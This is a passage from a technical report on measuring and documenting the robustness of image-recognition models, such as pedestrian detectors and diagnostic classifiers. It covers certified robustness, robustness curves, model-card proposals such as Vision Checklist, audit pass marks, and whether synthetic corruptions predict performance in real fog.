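2. Make many copies of the image, add random Gaussian noise to each, and let the model classify them. The most frequent class becomes the answer.
3. From a fresh batch of noisy copies, calculate a lower limit *p*₁ for the probability of that class and an upper limit *p*₂ for the probability of the runner-up, at a chosen confidence level.
4. If *p*₁ is larger than *p*₂, the certified radius is *R* = (*σ*/2) · [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)], where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

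If the runner-up's probability *p*₂ is known only to be at most 1 − *p*₁, the formula becomes *R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*₁). With *σ* = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 for *p*₁ = 0.9 and 1.16 for *p*₁ = 0.99.

The proof uses the fact that moving an image by *δ* moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by *δ*. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all models that give the class probability *p*₁ at the original image, the probability falls most for one with a straight boundary at right angles to *δ*. Even for that model, it only falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − ‖*δ*‖/*σ*), which stays above one half as long as ‖*δ*‖ is less than *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*₁). The proof doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so it works for networks of any size.

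Certified accuracy at radius *r* is the share of test images with a correct answer and a certified radius of at least *r*. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at 3. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, let a second model choose the noise level for each image and report gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% on ImageNet at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The ordinary procedure runs the network thousands of times or more for each image, which would probably be too slow for a car approaching a pedestrian. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) cuts the computing time almost tenfold. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier with its majority vote, so it doesn't cover the product if the manufacturer installs the plain network to save time.

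Formal verifiers check robustness without random sampling. An exact verifier determines whether any change within the radius alters the answer. A conservative verifier calculates bounds on the values that the permitted images can produce at each layer of the network. It issues a certificate if these bounds guarantee that the top class stays ahead, and otherwise it leaves the question open. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), most verifiers can only handle models much smaller than those in practical use. Another approach is to build the network so that its scores cannot change faster than a known rate. If the top class leads by *m* and that lead can shrink by at most *K* per unit of distance, no change smaller than *m*/*K* can alter the answer. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to networks with a billion parameters.

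*LipNeXt* also objects that smoothing can certify an image falsely, typically with a probability below 0.1%, and considers this unacceptable for security-critical uses. That risk looks small next to the 7% of nearby pedestrians that an emergency brake's requirements allow it to miss. The small radius is a more serious limitation. An ℓ2 radius of 1 covers a change of 8 brightness steps in 1,000 pixels. An attacker who may alter every pixel by 4 steps, as in the ImageNet attacks, can move a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels a distance of about 6. Becker and colleagues' measurements of the mildest ImageNet-C fog imply a distance of roughly 78 for an image of that size, so a certificate with a radius of 1 or even 3 offers no assurance about fog.

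For the same model and the same limit, the true worst-case accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under any actual attack. A report that gave both bounds would show how much remains unknown. Published figures can rarely be combined this way, because most attack results use the ℓ∞ norm and most smoothing certificates use the ℓ2 norm. Smoothing was also designed for classifiers, and a detector that returns a varying number of boxes has no single answer to certify.

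### Robustness curves

A robustness curve plots performance against the strength of the perturbation. For example, two pedestrian detectors might be tested in five increasing densities of fog. The first finds 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the pedestrians, and the second finds 95%, 95%, 95%, 55% and 10%. Both average 70%, but a designer who can switch the system off in dense fog would want the second detector, and one who cannot would probably want the first.

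Brown and colleagues, writing for the US Department of Defense, recommend that evaluators encourage such curves and, where appropriate, require them. They would prioritize the model that tolerates the largest perturbation before falling below the required performance, even if it does slightly worse on clean data. That advice could affect the choice between models A and B. If their error rates kept rising linearly beyond the tested corruption strength, both would reach 35% at twice that strength, and B would be better at higher strengths. Two data points per model are not enough to tell whether the error rates rise linearly.

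The horizontal axis of a robustness curve, which shows severity, needs as much care as the vertical one. Becker and colleagues measured how much the ImageNet-C corruptions change COCO images and found that elastic stretching distorts them far less at severity 3 than at severity 2. Two programs that both offer "Gaussian blur" at severities 1 to 5 also blur by different amounts. A curve plotted against severity numbers can therefore have bumps caused by the software rather than the model. Where physical measures exist, such as lux, metres of visibility or the percentage of light remaining (4.5% in the drone test), they avoid this problem.

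Curves for attacks and certificates can also mislead. Accuracy under attack must collapse once *ε* is large enough to turn any image into any other, so if the curve stays high, the attack is broken. For certificates, Cohen and colleagues list the result from the best noise level at each radius. Their four ImageNet results therefore come from three classifiers, and a buyer could not have had all four from one classifier. The classifier with 49% at a radius of 0.5 used the weakest noise, and Sun and colleagues point out that no single noise level does well at both small and large radii.

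### Accuracy, reliability and safety

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a given set of images, while robustness concerns what happens to those answers when the images change. A model that answered "no pedestrian" to everything would be perfectly stable, and a verifier could certify it for any radius. Hendrycks and Dietterich define one measure of this stability, P(*f*(*ε*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)), where *ε* now stands for a slight random change such as a small shift or tilt. The formula does not include the correct label, so the measure is useful only alongside an accuracy figure.

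Engineers call a system reliable if it keeps doing its job over time under stated conditions. In machine learning, the word often means that a model's confidence can be trusted. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models that answer questions about images and found that mild corruption sometimes raised their accuracy. Some of the gain came from unstable answers that flipped from wrong to right, while the probabilities behind the answers got worse. A table of accuracies would show this as an improvement. In a system like SMIRK, which brakes only above a confidence threshold, a shift in confidence can matter even when the preferred answer stays the same.

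Safety depends on the whole system, as Arnold and colleagues argued when they proposed FactSheets. For example, a car with a very robust detector is still unsafe if its brakes respond late.

### When the right answer changes

Nearly all these scores compare the model's answer for the changed image with the original image's label. This is fair only if the change doesn't alter the correct answer. A difference of 4 brightness steps surely doesn't, but this is less certain for stronger changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often obscures an object's class. Goli and Farnia (2024) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* that strong smoothing noise can significantly reduce an image's visibility.

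Heavy occlusion is a harder case because the label can remain true after the image has lost the evidence for it. Suppose a tester covers a pedestrian with a grey rectangle until only one shoe is visible. The person is still there, and the car should still brake. If the rectangle covers the shoe as well, a detector that still reports a pedestrian is guessing from the pavement and the crossing, but it would be scored as robust. Similarly, if the rectangle hides the only infected part of a lung, the patient still has pneumonia, but the best answer is that the X-ray does not show enough. Designers should still test occlusion, because parked vans do hide people. However, retraining cannot remove misses of fully hidden pedestrians, so designers should treat them as a reason to lower speeds or add another sensor.

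In a patch-shuffling test, the tester cuts the photograph into, say, 16 squares and rearranges them at random, and the model passes if it still answers "pedestrian". But a drop in confidence may well be the better result, because a head in one corner and two legs in another no longer form a pedestrian. A model that doesn't react to the shuffling probably relies on texture and small details much more than on how the parts fit together, so it might also make a car brake for a pile of coats. For a chest X-ray, it is less clear which result is better, because a cloudy patch of lung could remain recognisable wherever it ends up. For detectors, shuffling also moves the contents of the image while the true boxes stay where they were. Becker and colleagues warn of this problem for elastic stretching, where part of the measured loss comes from labels that no longer fit the image.

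Testers can check the assumption by showing the changed images to people. Reznik and colleagues did so with 1,008 pictures they had generated to make pairs of attack-resistant classifiers disagree. Ten people chose between the two classifiers' answers for each picture. On the pictures designed to separate a given classifier from another, a person's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time and matched the classifier's answer about 50% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance. The researchers selected difficult pictures, so the result does not carry over to ordinary photographs, but it does show that a classifier can resist small changes and still draw the line between two classes where people would not.

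A robustness report could use the method on a small scale by having a few people judge a sample of images at each severity. If they recognise a pedestrian in only 60 of 100 heavily covered images, a detector that finds 58 is doing nearly as well as the images allow. If a detector finds 80, it is worth checking what information in the images it is using.

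## Proposals to put standard robustness tests into model cards

A developer who wants to report robustness in a model card still has to decide which images to alter, in what way and how strongly. Du and colleagues proposed Vision Checklist in 2022 to make those choices more uniform. The program alters labelled images in set ways, runs an image classifier on them and produces a report intended for the model card's evaluation section. Other groups have proposed their own tests, or standard forms for reporting whatever tests a developer has run. The groups disagree most about whether anyone should set a pass mark.

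### Four operators and six tests

Vision Checklist cuts each image into patches and changes some of them. It has four operators for this. Rotation turns patches on the spot, and occlusion replaces them with an uninformative background. Blurring lowers the resolution, and shuffling puts the patches back in a different order. Six types of test build on these operators or add methods of their own:

| Test type | What the program does |
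|---|---|
| Random | Alters patches picked at random, as if all of them mattered equally |
| Central and outer | Alters only the middle of the image or only the edges, on the assumption that the middle matters more for the label |
| Adversarial | Searches for a damaging change with projected gradient descent (PGD) |
| Counterfactual | Finds the regions the model relied on most and fills them in |
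| Out-of-distribution | Uses images from a different distribution, for example with the background replaced |
| Visual explanation | Highlights the regions that contributed most to the answer, so that a person can judge whether they make sense |

The running example is a photo of a cougar, classified by ViT, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. ViT still recognised the cougar when half the patches were rotated and when the centre of the picture was occluded. It gave a wrong answer when the patches were reordered, and a PGD attack made it answer "lion".

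The visual explanations are pictures rather than scores. Du and colleagues used two common tools, LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the answer. On the original photo, both highlighted the cougar's muzzle, ears and coat. After the program rotated the outer patches, LIME gave more weight to the edges than to the muzzle, while SHAP still gave more weight to the centre. A designer may learn from this disagreement, but a regulator would find it hard to set a limit on it.

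### The template and what it leaves open

To produce tests in bulk, the user fills in a template of roughly this form: if a random *p*% of the patches are rotated, *q*% of the resulting images keep their label. The user can raise *p* step by step to get a robustness curve, or combine operators, for instance by rotating patches and then occluding some.

The template does not make clear whether "label" means the model's answer, which would make *q* a pass mark, or what the picture still shows, which would make *q* an assumption about the test. In their experiments, Du and colleagues assume that every altered image keeps its original label, and they call the share that the model labels correctly its "pass rate". They do not report checking this assumption with human viewers. They also recommend no values for *p* and *q*, so a developer could report a "pass" at any level it liked.

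Stating the assumption openly is still an advance on most robustness tables, and it follows from the four demands that Du and colleagues make on any evaluation:

- Faithfulness: other people can repeat the test and get the same results, which requires a precise statement of what the tester did and what the tester assumed about the labels.
- Sufficiency: the tester draws on the whole dataset, including the training images, and on data from other distributions.
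- Necessity: the tester examines correct answers as well as errors, and compares groups of images.
- Identifiability: a given setting leads to only one set of results.

The last demand is harder to meet than it looks because Vision Checklist picks patches at random and PGD often starts from a random point, so two runs with the same settings can give different results. To meet it, a developer would have to publish the random seed or report the spread over many runs.

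### Results on two models

Du and colleagues tested ViT and ResNet-50. For general image recognition they used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, three collections of small pictures. For distribution shift they used ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-C and Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with replaced backgrounds. The medical images were chest X-rays from CheXpert and lymph node tissue slides from Camelyon17. The results appear as bar charts without numerical values, so they show which changes did more damage but not exactly how much.

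Occlusion did much more harm than rotation or blurring. Changes to the centre of the image did more harm than changes elsewhere, and both models were very sensitive to central occlusion on the medical images. ViT was more robust than ResNet-50 to altered patches and to the corruptions and shifts in the ImageNet sets.

The central occlusion result is hard for a regulator to interpret. Du and colleagues take the drop in performance as a sign that the models relied on the important part of the image, which counts in their favour. But the same drop lowers the pass rate, even if the occlusion hid the only tumour cells on a slide and no model could have found them.

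ViT's advantage over ResNet-50 is similarly hard to interpret. Du and colleagues conclude that ViT has learned features that survive changes to the patches, but earlier in the paper they describe patch rotation as a test of whether a model relies on "non-robust features" once the picture's meaning has been corrupted. By that description, a model that keeps giving the same answer may be the worse one. The test's design may also have favored ViT, which already divides images into patches. ResNet-50 passes small filters across the whole picture and would process the artificial edges between patches as part of the image. ViT's better results on the ImageNet sets do not have these problems, so they are better evidence that it is more robust.

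The Waterbirds result is easier to use. Both models did well on average but clearly worse on their worst combination of bird and background, and a visual explanation for ViT showed that the model relied heavily on the background. A designer who found this in a pedestrian detector would know to test it on people in unusual places, such as on a motorway.

### Test cases from training images

The demand for sufficiency conflicts with the ordinary practice of keeping training images out of the test. Du and colleagues support the demand by citing earlier work on error analysis, according to which a small test subset reveals only 5% to 10% of the errors that the entire dataset does. Someone looking for rare failures would want to search as many images as possible.

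A published pass rate, by contrast, is meant to predict performance on images the model has never processed. Brown and colleagues therefore insist on separate data, and warn that results on data from the design process make a model look more capable than it is. Altering a training image doesn't make it new, because the model may still recognise what is left of it. Even a different image of the same person can be too similar. Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023) note in *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* that the developers of CheXNet, a pneumonia detector, at first had X-rays of the same patients in both the training and test sets, and therefore overestimated its performance.

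Pooling training and test images could greatly inflate the pass rate on a card, because training sets are usually bigger than test sets. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and a model labels 95% of the occluded training images correctly but only 80% of the occluded test images. The pooled pass rate is 92.5%, so a hospital that relied on it would expect an error rate of 7.5% on occluded images instead of about 20%.

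Developers can still include training images in the report if they list them separately. A failure on an altered training image still counts, and is arguably worrying, because the model was trained on the original. A success is much less informative. The gap between the pass rates on training images and other images is also worth reporting, because a wide gap suggests that the model has memorised its training data.

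### The card as a boundary object

Du and colleagues describe the model card as a possible "boundary object", a term Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced in 1989 in the sociology of science. Du and colleagues use it to mean something that helps people from different disciplines translate technical ideas and find a common language. They hope designers, deployers and regulators could use the card to make commitments to one another, and that regulators could use it to understand a model's errors and set acceptable limits. They suggest updating the card regularly, because medical device regulators in Britain and the United States are interested in performance both before and after approval.

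Suppose a card gives a pass rate of 80% with half the patches occluded. A designer might take this as a reason to add a radar, a deployer might ask how often parked vans hide half a pedestrian on its routes, and a regulator needs to know whether 80% is enough. All three can discuss the figure, but it is enough to answer only the designer's question, and only if another detector does better. Du and colleagues tested models, not readers, so the benefit to readers remains a hope. They also acknowledge that a shared document does not settle who is responsible when an approved system harms someone.

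### Traffic signs and combined changes

A year before Vision Checklist, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tested two traffic sign classifiers with a stricter measure in *Robustness testing of AI systems*. Their robustness score starts from the images a network already classifies correctly. An image counts as robust only if the answer stays correct under every change the test finds within a stated range. If the range is 15 degrees of rotation, a single wrong answer at 11 degrees fails the image. With a pass rate like that of Vision Checklist, the same image would pass whenever the random change happened to be harmless.

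The two networks were right on 99.0% and 97.4% of the test images from a German collection with 43 kinds of sign. Both scored at least 93.9% for random noise, rotation and uniform changes in brightness or hue. Berghoff and colleagues had trained them on slightly rotated and recoloured signs, which they suspect partly explains the good scores. Both networks became far more fragile when the brightness could vary across a sign, as it does in patchy sunlight, and very few images were robust to a single sticker of varying size and position. When every pixel could change slightly, about half the images remained robust for the less accurate network and virtually none for the more accurate one, so a buyer who chose by accuracy would have picked the network that was more fragile to this kind of change.

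Berghoff and colleagues also tested combined changes. One network scored 94.7% when the sign's position in the picture could change, 93.0% when its size could change, and 85.5% when both could change. The separate tests had failure rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, so at most 12.3% of the images failed at least one of them, yet 14.5% failed the combined test. If the ranges were the same, at least 2.2% of the images passed both separate tests but failed the combined one. A card with one line per perturbation would miss these failures, even though a real sign is often both off-centre and far away.

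The networks came from a research project with few resources, and Berghoff and colleagues expect carmakers' models to be more robust. Regardless of the networks' scores, they recommend a standard method with concrete test criteria and compulsory compliance for safety-critical uses such as automated driving.

### An evaluator who is not the developer

Brown and colleagues, who recommended robustness curves for US defence evaluations, also divide the work between developer and evaluator, which the model card does not do. The developer trains the model, and a separate evaluator tests it on images the developer has never had. After each test, the evaluator should preferably switch to new images, or else obtain the model and run it without sharing any data. The developer may report its own results, but these do not replace the evaluator's. Brown and colleagues also want developers to predict their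 test results, because a large gap between prediction and result suggests overfitting, where the model fits its training data too closely.

The evaluator also decides what performance to require. It may be more lenient on data that differ greatly from what the designers assumed, and it must tell the model's operators which conditions it tested. This removes the main objection to a developer's own robustness report, which is that the developer chose the tests. But it works because the Department of Defense is a powerful customer that can refuse to buy, and a hospital that downloads a free model can't put that pressure on its developer.

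### Cards for certification bodies

Brajovic and colleagues, most of them at Fraunhofer institutes and one at the carmaker Audi, based their proposal on auditors' needs. They interviewed certification bodies and linked their requirements, where they could, to articles of the EU's AI Act, then still a draft. They propose four cards, covering the use case, the data, the model and its operation. The cards include a requirement from the certification bodies that is not in the draft Act, that developers explain why a conventional method without machine learning would not be good enough.

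The model card in this set has a line for the minimum performance required in production, with reasons from the field of application, and a section on real-world testing. Developers should plan these tests with experts from the field, ideally before they train the first model, and include edge cases, disturbances and changes in the surroundings. If real-world testing is impossible, they should run stress tests on a computer. They then record the test design, the results, the model's limits and any action taken.

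Brajovic and colleagues give a formula for the size of a test set but do not say which stress tests to run. The formula is *n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*ε*², where *p* is the expected error rate, *ε* the acceptable margin and *z* a constant that depends on the confidence level. For an error rate of 1%, a margin of one percentage point and 99% confidence, *n* is 659. That margin is as wide as the error rate, so it would be of little use for a rare and dangerous error. If the developer has no idea of the error rate and sets *p* to 0.5, as is usual, the same margin and confidence level require more than 16,000 randomly chosen images. The developer would need that many for each condition, such as fog or dusk, to report its error rate with the same precision.

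For a certification body, the advantage over Vision Checklist is that the pass mark and the reasons for it are on record. An auditor can ask why a developer considered a miss rate of 7% acceptable. But results from two developers could still be as hard to compare as they are with the original model card.

### Robustness Gym and cards for language models

Before Vision Checklist, *Robustness Gym* (Goel et al., 2021) combined four kinds of robustness test for language models in one toolkit: results for subgroups of the data, altered inputs, additional test sets and adversarial attacks. These correspond closely to the tests for image models, namely worst-group accuracy, corruptions, natural shifts and PGD. In a trial with a sentiment-modelling team, the toolkit revealed performance drops of 18% or more. This is modest evidence that a working team can learn something new from such a report, which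 the Vision Checklist experiments did not examine.

*NL-Augmenter* (2021) points out that the toolkit takes its alterations from existing software libraries. The project's researchers instead invited others to contribute alterations in exchange for co-authorship, and collected 117. A large collection gives testers more choice, but it also makes it easier for developers to report only the favourable results, unless someone else decides which tests belong in the card.

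Later proposals have concentrated on the form of the report. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, argue that model cards take too long to write, treat test results as one topic among many and often end up where nobody looks. Their EvalCard is a short table that should appear wherever people access the model. It lists the types of input and output tested, the languages, and the capability and safety results, with the benchmark and metric for each result. It also includes footnotes. Developers report whatever tests they have run, and no benchmark is compulsory.

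This format has no field for robustness. The maker of a pedestrian detector could enter "image" as the input, give a good score on a standard benchmark, and fill in every field without reporting night-time results. Dhar and colleagues recognise the danger of "compliance washing", in which companies meet a disclosure rule with incomplete or flattering information. They suggest that regulators could make a minimum set of fields mandatory, but they have not worked out how the card would fit into a compliance procedure or tested it with users.

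### Cards that software can read

Programs can't easily compare model cards because every developer writes them differently. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) counted 947 different section names in the cards it examined, and information on evaluation appeared under 52 of them. It proposes a core of 20 to 30 fields. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), most cards are PDFs or web pages, and no common data format is widely used.

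*Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the software company Red Hat, had already called for a specification with minimum fields and a standard place for evaluation results, so that a company's existing tools could read the card and enforce the company's policies. A rescue service's software could then reject any person detector whose card has no results for dim light. Some formats also support legal checks. Compliance Cards, summarised in *PASTA* (2026), encode information relevant to the AI Act so that a rule-based algorithm can predict whether a system complies. However, the prediction can only be as good as the entries, and the algorithm cannot detect that a developer tested only in mild rain.

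The most developed of these formats in use is the Evaluation Card of the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities, companies and other organisations. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public site that gathers about 102,000 existing results for 5,816 models, so developers do not have to fill in another form. Each score is listed in a hierarchy that runs from a family of benchmarks down to the particular subset and metric. ImageNet-C would fit this scheme well, because a reader could go from the average to the error rate for, say, severe fog.

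The site adds four signals to the scores, which show whether the published settings are enough to repeat the test, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported the result, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. Readers can choose between a view with all the technical details, meant for researchers, and a plain-language summary for regulators and other non-specialists. This is a more practical version of the boundary object, since both groups use the same record without reading the same page. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, whose comments were mostly favourable, but they have not yet systematically studied how well people use the site.

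The signals show that most scores have little support. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the results, and only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. The missing settings are mostly ones that matter for language models, such as the limit on answer length. For a perception model, the equivalents would be the severity of the blur, the software that produced it and the random seed.

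Robustness results are welcome on the site but not required. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* warns that a record with strong capability scores "reads as incomplete" if it has nothing on safety, robustness or fairness. The site shows such gaps but deliberately gives no grades and sets no thresholds.

The *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (2025) comes closest to a card devoted to robustness. It includes a protocol for producing the measurements and matches its fields to Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the AI Act. It is for models that analyse time series, such as a machine's sensor readings, so a maker of camera systems could borrow the structure but would need different tests. It also documents only the model, not the complete system.

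### Who sets the pass mark

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, distinguish between a test result and a claim, which most of these formats do not. A result might be "found 88% of pedestrians in moderate fog". An auditor needs a claim to check it against, which names the system, the condition and the criterion for acceptance, such as "finds at least 93% of pedestrians within 50 metres at a visibility of 100 metres". Without the criterion, an auditor can confirm that the 88% is correct but can't judge whether it is high enough.

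Researchers collected 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 papers and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, and the practitioners' comments led to one more requirement, about components from outside suppliers. The ratings show that practitioners consider the list sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether an audit that follows it finds more faults.

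Two of the requirements are in tension: using standard metrics and benchmarks, so that results are comparable between systems, and adapting the perturbations and thresholds to the field of application. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) also argues for choosing perturbations to suit the use, the data and the model. In the traffic sign study, Berghoff and colleagues expect their basic tests, such as noise and rotation, to transfer easily to other image models, while tests like the one with stickers would need adapting. A standard could therefore meet both requirements by prescribing a common core of tests for all perception models and leaving the additional tests and the limits to each industry. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, names three quantities that such limits could cover in high-risk uses, without proposing values for them: performance on the worst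 group, tolerance of corruptions, and the loss of performance on unfamiliar data.

| Proposal | Tests | Metric | Main readers | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Altered patches, attacks, new backgrounds, visual explanations | Share of altered images with a correct answer | Designers, deployers, regulators | The user may enter one; no recommended value |
| Berghoff and colleagues | Noise, geometry, colour, stickers, combinations | Share of correctly classified images that withstand every change found in a range | Developers; a future testing authority | None yet, but they want compulsory criteria |
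| Brown and colleagues | Random and worst-case changes, shifted data | Performance plotted against the size of the change | Defence evaluators and operators | Set by the evaluator |
| Brajovic and colleagues | Real-world tests, or stress tests of the developer's choice | The developer's choice, with reasons | Developers and auditors | Set by the developer, with reasons |
| Goel and colleagues | Subgroups, altered texts, test sets, attacks | Performance on each test | Developers and researchers | None |
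| Dhar and colleagues | Whatever the developer has run | The metric of each benchmark | Users, researchers, regulators | None |
| Reuel and colleagues | Existing published results | Published scores with four signals about their documentation | Researchers; policymakers and other non-specialists | None, deliberately |
| Owotogbe and colleagues | Chosen to suit the field | Standard metrics where they exist | Auditors | Required for every claim; the value depends on the field |

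None of these proposals sets a number that a pedestrian detector or a diagnostic program would have to reach. The developers of the SMIRK emergency brake set one, but they derived it for a single function on rural roads. A researcher who designs a general test can't know what a particular car does with a detection, so it is reasonable to leave the number to someone else. But a regulator who receives a standard robustness report still has to find the limit elsewhere.

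### The argument behind the proposals

The proposals that address regulators or auditors rely on much the same argument, although none of them sets it out in full. It has five premises:

1. The tests represent real conditions. A detector that copes with grey patches or software fog must also be more likely to cope with parked vans and actual fog.
2. The figures are sound. Another tester with the same model would get about the same result, the sample is large enough, and the developer has not picked the favourable tests.
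3. Readers understand the figures and use them. The card must exist, contain the results and reach the person who decides, and that person must draw the right conclusion.
4. A model's results bear on the safety of the system. Fewer missed pedestrians in the test must mean fewer collisions once the detector is working with a particular camera, radar, brake and driver.
5. Certification rules give such evidence a place. An official must be allowed to take the report into account, and ideally the rules say what it has to contain.

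If all five premises are true, a robustness report can inform the decision to approve a pedestrian detector or a diagnostic program. A designer choosing between two detectors needs much less. The tests only have to rank the two correctly, the designer can repeat them if the figures look doubtful, and certification rules do not apply. A deployer needs more than a designer but less than a regulator. A hospital, for example, needs to know how often the software will miss a pneumonia on its own machines, but it can refuse to buy without justifying the refusal under any rule. Only the regulator depends on all five premises, and even a very good set of tests would establish just the first two.

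## Whether perturbation tests predict performance in real conditions

Researchers test whether detectors that cope better with simulated fog also cope better with real fog by scoring the same models on altered images and on photographs of real fog. A designer only needs the altered images to rank the detectors correctly, but a regulator also needs the error rates to be roughly right, which is a much stricter requirement. If every detector missed three times as many pedestrians in real fog as in simulated fog, the ranking would still be correct, but every published miss rate would be far too low.

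### ImageNet classifiers on new photographs

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. The synthetic conditions included 38 image corruptions and several PGD attacks. The natural conditions, which used unmodified pictures, included ImageNet-V2 (a repeat of the original test set with new photos) and sets of neighbouring video frames.

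Models with better ordinary accuracy usually do better on new photos too, so the researchers subtracted that effect. Their measure is effective robustness, a version of which *DINOv3* reports for detectors:

ρ(*f*) = *a*₂(*f*) − β(*a*₁(*f*))

where *a*₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on the ordinary test set and *a*₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard model with the same *a*₁. They estimated it from 78 models whose developers had taken no special measures for robustness.

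Models with high effective robustness to corruptions mostly lacked it on ImageNet-V2. The correlation with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for attacks, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. No single synthetic test consistently predicted robustness to natural shifts, although some, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, did better than others.

These figures are weaker evidence against corruption tests than they appear. Ordinary accuracy already predicted ImageNet-V2 accuracy almost perfectly for the standard models, so a corruption test could add little. Even the most robust of the accurate models gained only one or two percentage points. The ImageNet-V2 photos are also not especially dark, foggy or blurred, so there was no strong reason to expect a blur test to predict accuracy on them. The finding seems more worrying for a hospital, whose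 images differ from the training data in patients and scanners, than for a carmaker concerned about fog.

Taori and colleagues also found that a robustness figure can rise while the model gets worse. On one set of video frames, attack-resistant models were on average 6.7 points more accurate than their ordinary accuracy predicted. But the attack-resistant versions of ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the plain version. Only training on more varied data helped with several natural shifts, and it helped only a little. At best, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

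### Gains that depend on the training images

Developers often make a model more robust by altering its training images, which is called data augmentation. They are supposed to leave out the corruptions used in the test, but a different alteration can have much the same effect. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) gives the example of overlaying shifted copies of a picture, which looks rather like motion blur. Networks trained on such pictures, but not on motion blur itself, did much better under motion blur than an ordinary network. Networks trained on colour changes did no better than the ordinary network.

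The researchers measured this resemblance by first describing each alteration by the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a trained network. They then calculated the distance from each test corruption to the closest of 100,000 sampled training alterations. They used only the closest one because a network needs very few similar examples. In one experiment, the error under impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise. Across 512 training schemes, error tended to be lower when the distance was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

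Mintun and colleagues then built a second test. They wrote 30 new corruptions, kept the ten that least resembled ImageNet-C, and set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 did about equally badly on both tests.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar corruptions | Improvement over ordinary training, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1, then 2.0 |
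| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9, then 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8, then 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1, then 9.4 |

AugMix, which mixes several common alterations, and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise in square patches, perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C. On corruptions dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C, AugMix keeps more than half of its improvement and Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth. Robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline on these corruptions, so the new test isn't simply harder.

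A card that gave only the ImageNet-C score would therefore make the AugMix and Patch Gaussian models look equally good, even if neither developer had deliberately tuned a model for the test. Listing the training augmentations beside the score would at least give readers a reason to doubt it. Mintun and colleagues want evaluators to go further and hold back a set of dissimilar corruptions, just as they hold back test images.

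At about the same time as Taori and colleagues, a group led by Hendrycks reached a more favourable conclusion about whether synthetic robustness carries over to real images. Mintun and colleagues' result may also explain this disagreement. They suggest that the synthetic and real test sets may have resembled each other more in one study than in the other, but they did not test this.

### Models trained on web images

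Most of the networks in these studies were trained only on ImageNet. Many current vision models are trained on huge collections of web images, which include many blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that the older test sets were chosen to differ from ImageNet, so a web-trained model's good score on them may only mean that its training data already covered the condition. The paper introduces six distortions that should be rare even in web collections. These make the test difficult again, but distortions that almost never appear on the web are also unlikely to appear on the road.

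In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large web-trained models from OpenAI and Meta with nine kinds of common edit, such as JPEG compression and changes in brightness, and found them generally not robust. These models turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other software uses for tasks such as classification. How far an edit moved the embedding could predict how much performance the later task lost. A designer who builds a classifier on such a model can therefore use a perturbation test to predict how the same perturbation will affect the classifier. Whether the test also predicts performance in real conditions, such as at dusk, remains open.

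Synthetic and natural tests can still rank models differently. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares vision transformers trained in several ways. Their ranking under natural shift did not hold on ImageNet-C, where a fine-tuned model scored 75.5% and a model trained from scratch scored 72.2%, both ahead of three models that had learned by imitating another model (70.7% to 71.2%). The comparison includes only one training run each of the fine-tuned and from-scratch models, so it is weak evidence at most.

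### Simulated and recorded weather

For an emergency brake, the comparison that matters is between simulated and recorded weather. Most physical simulations of fog start from Koschmieder's law:

*I* = *J* · *t* + *A* · (1 − *t*), with *t* = e^(−β*d*)

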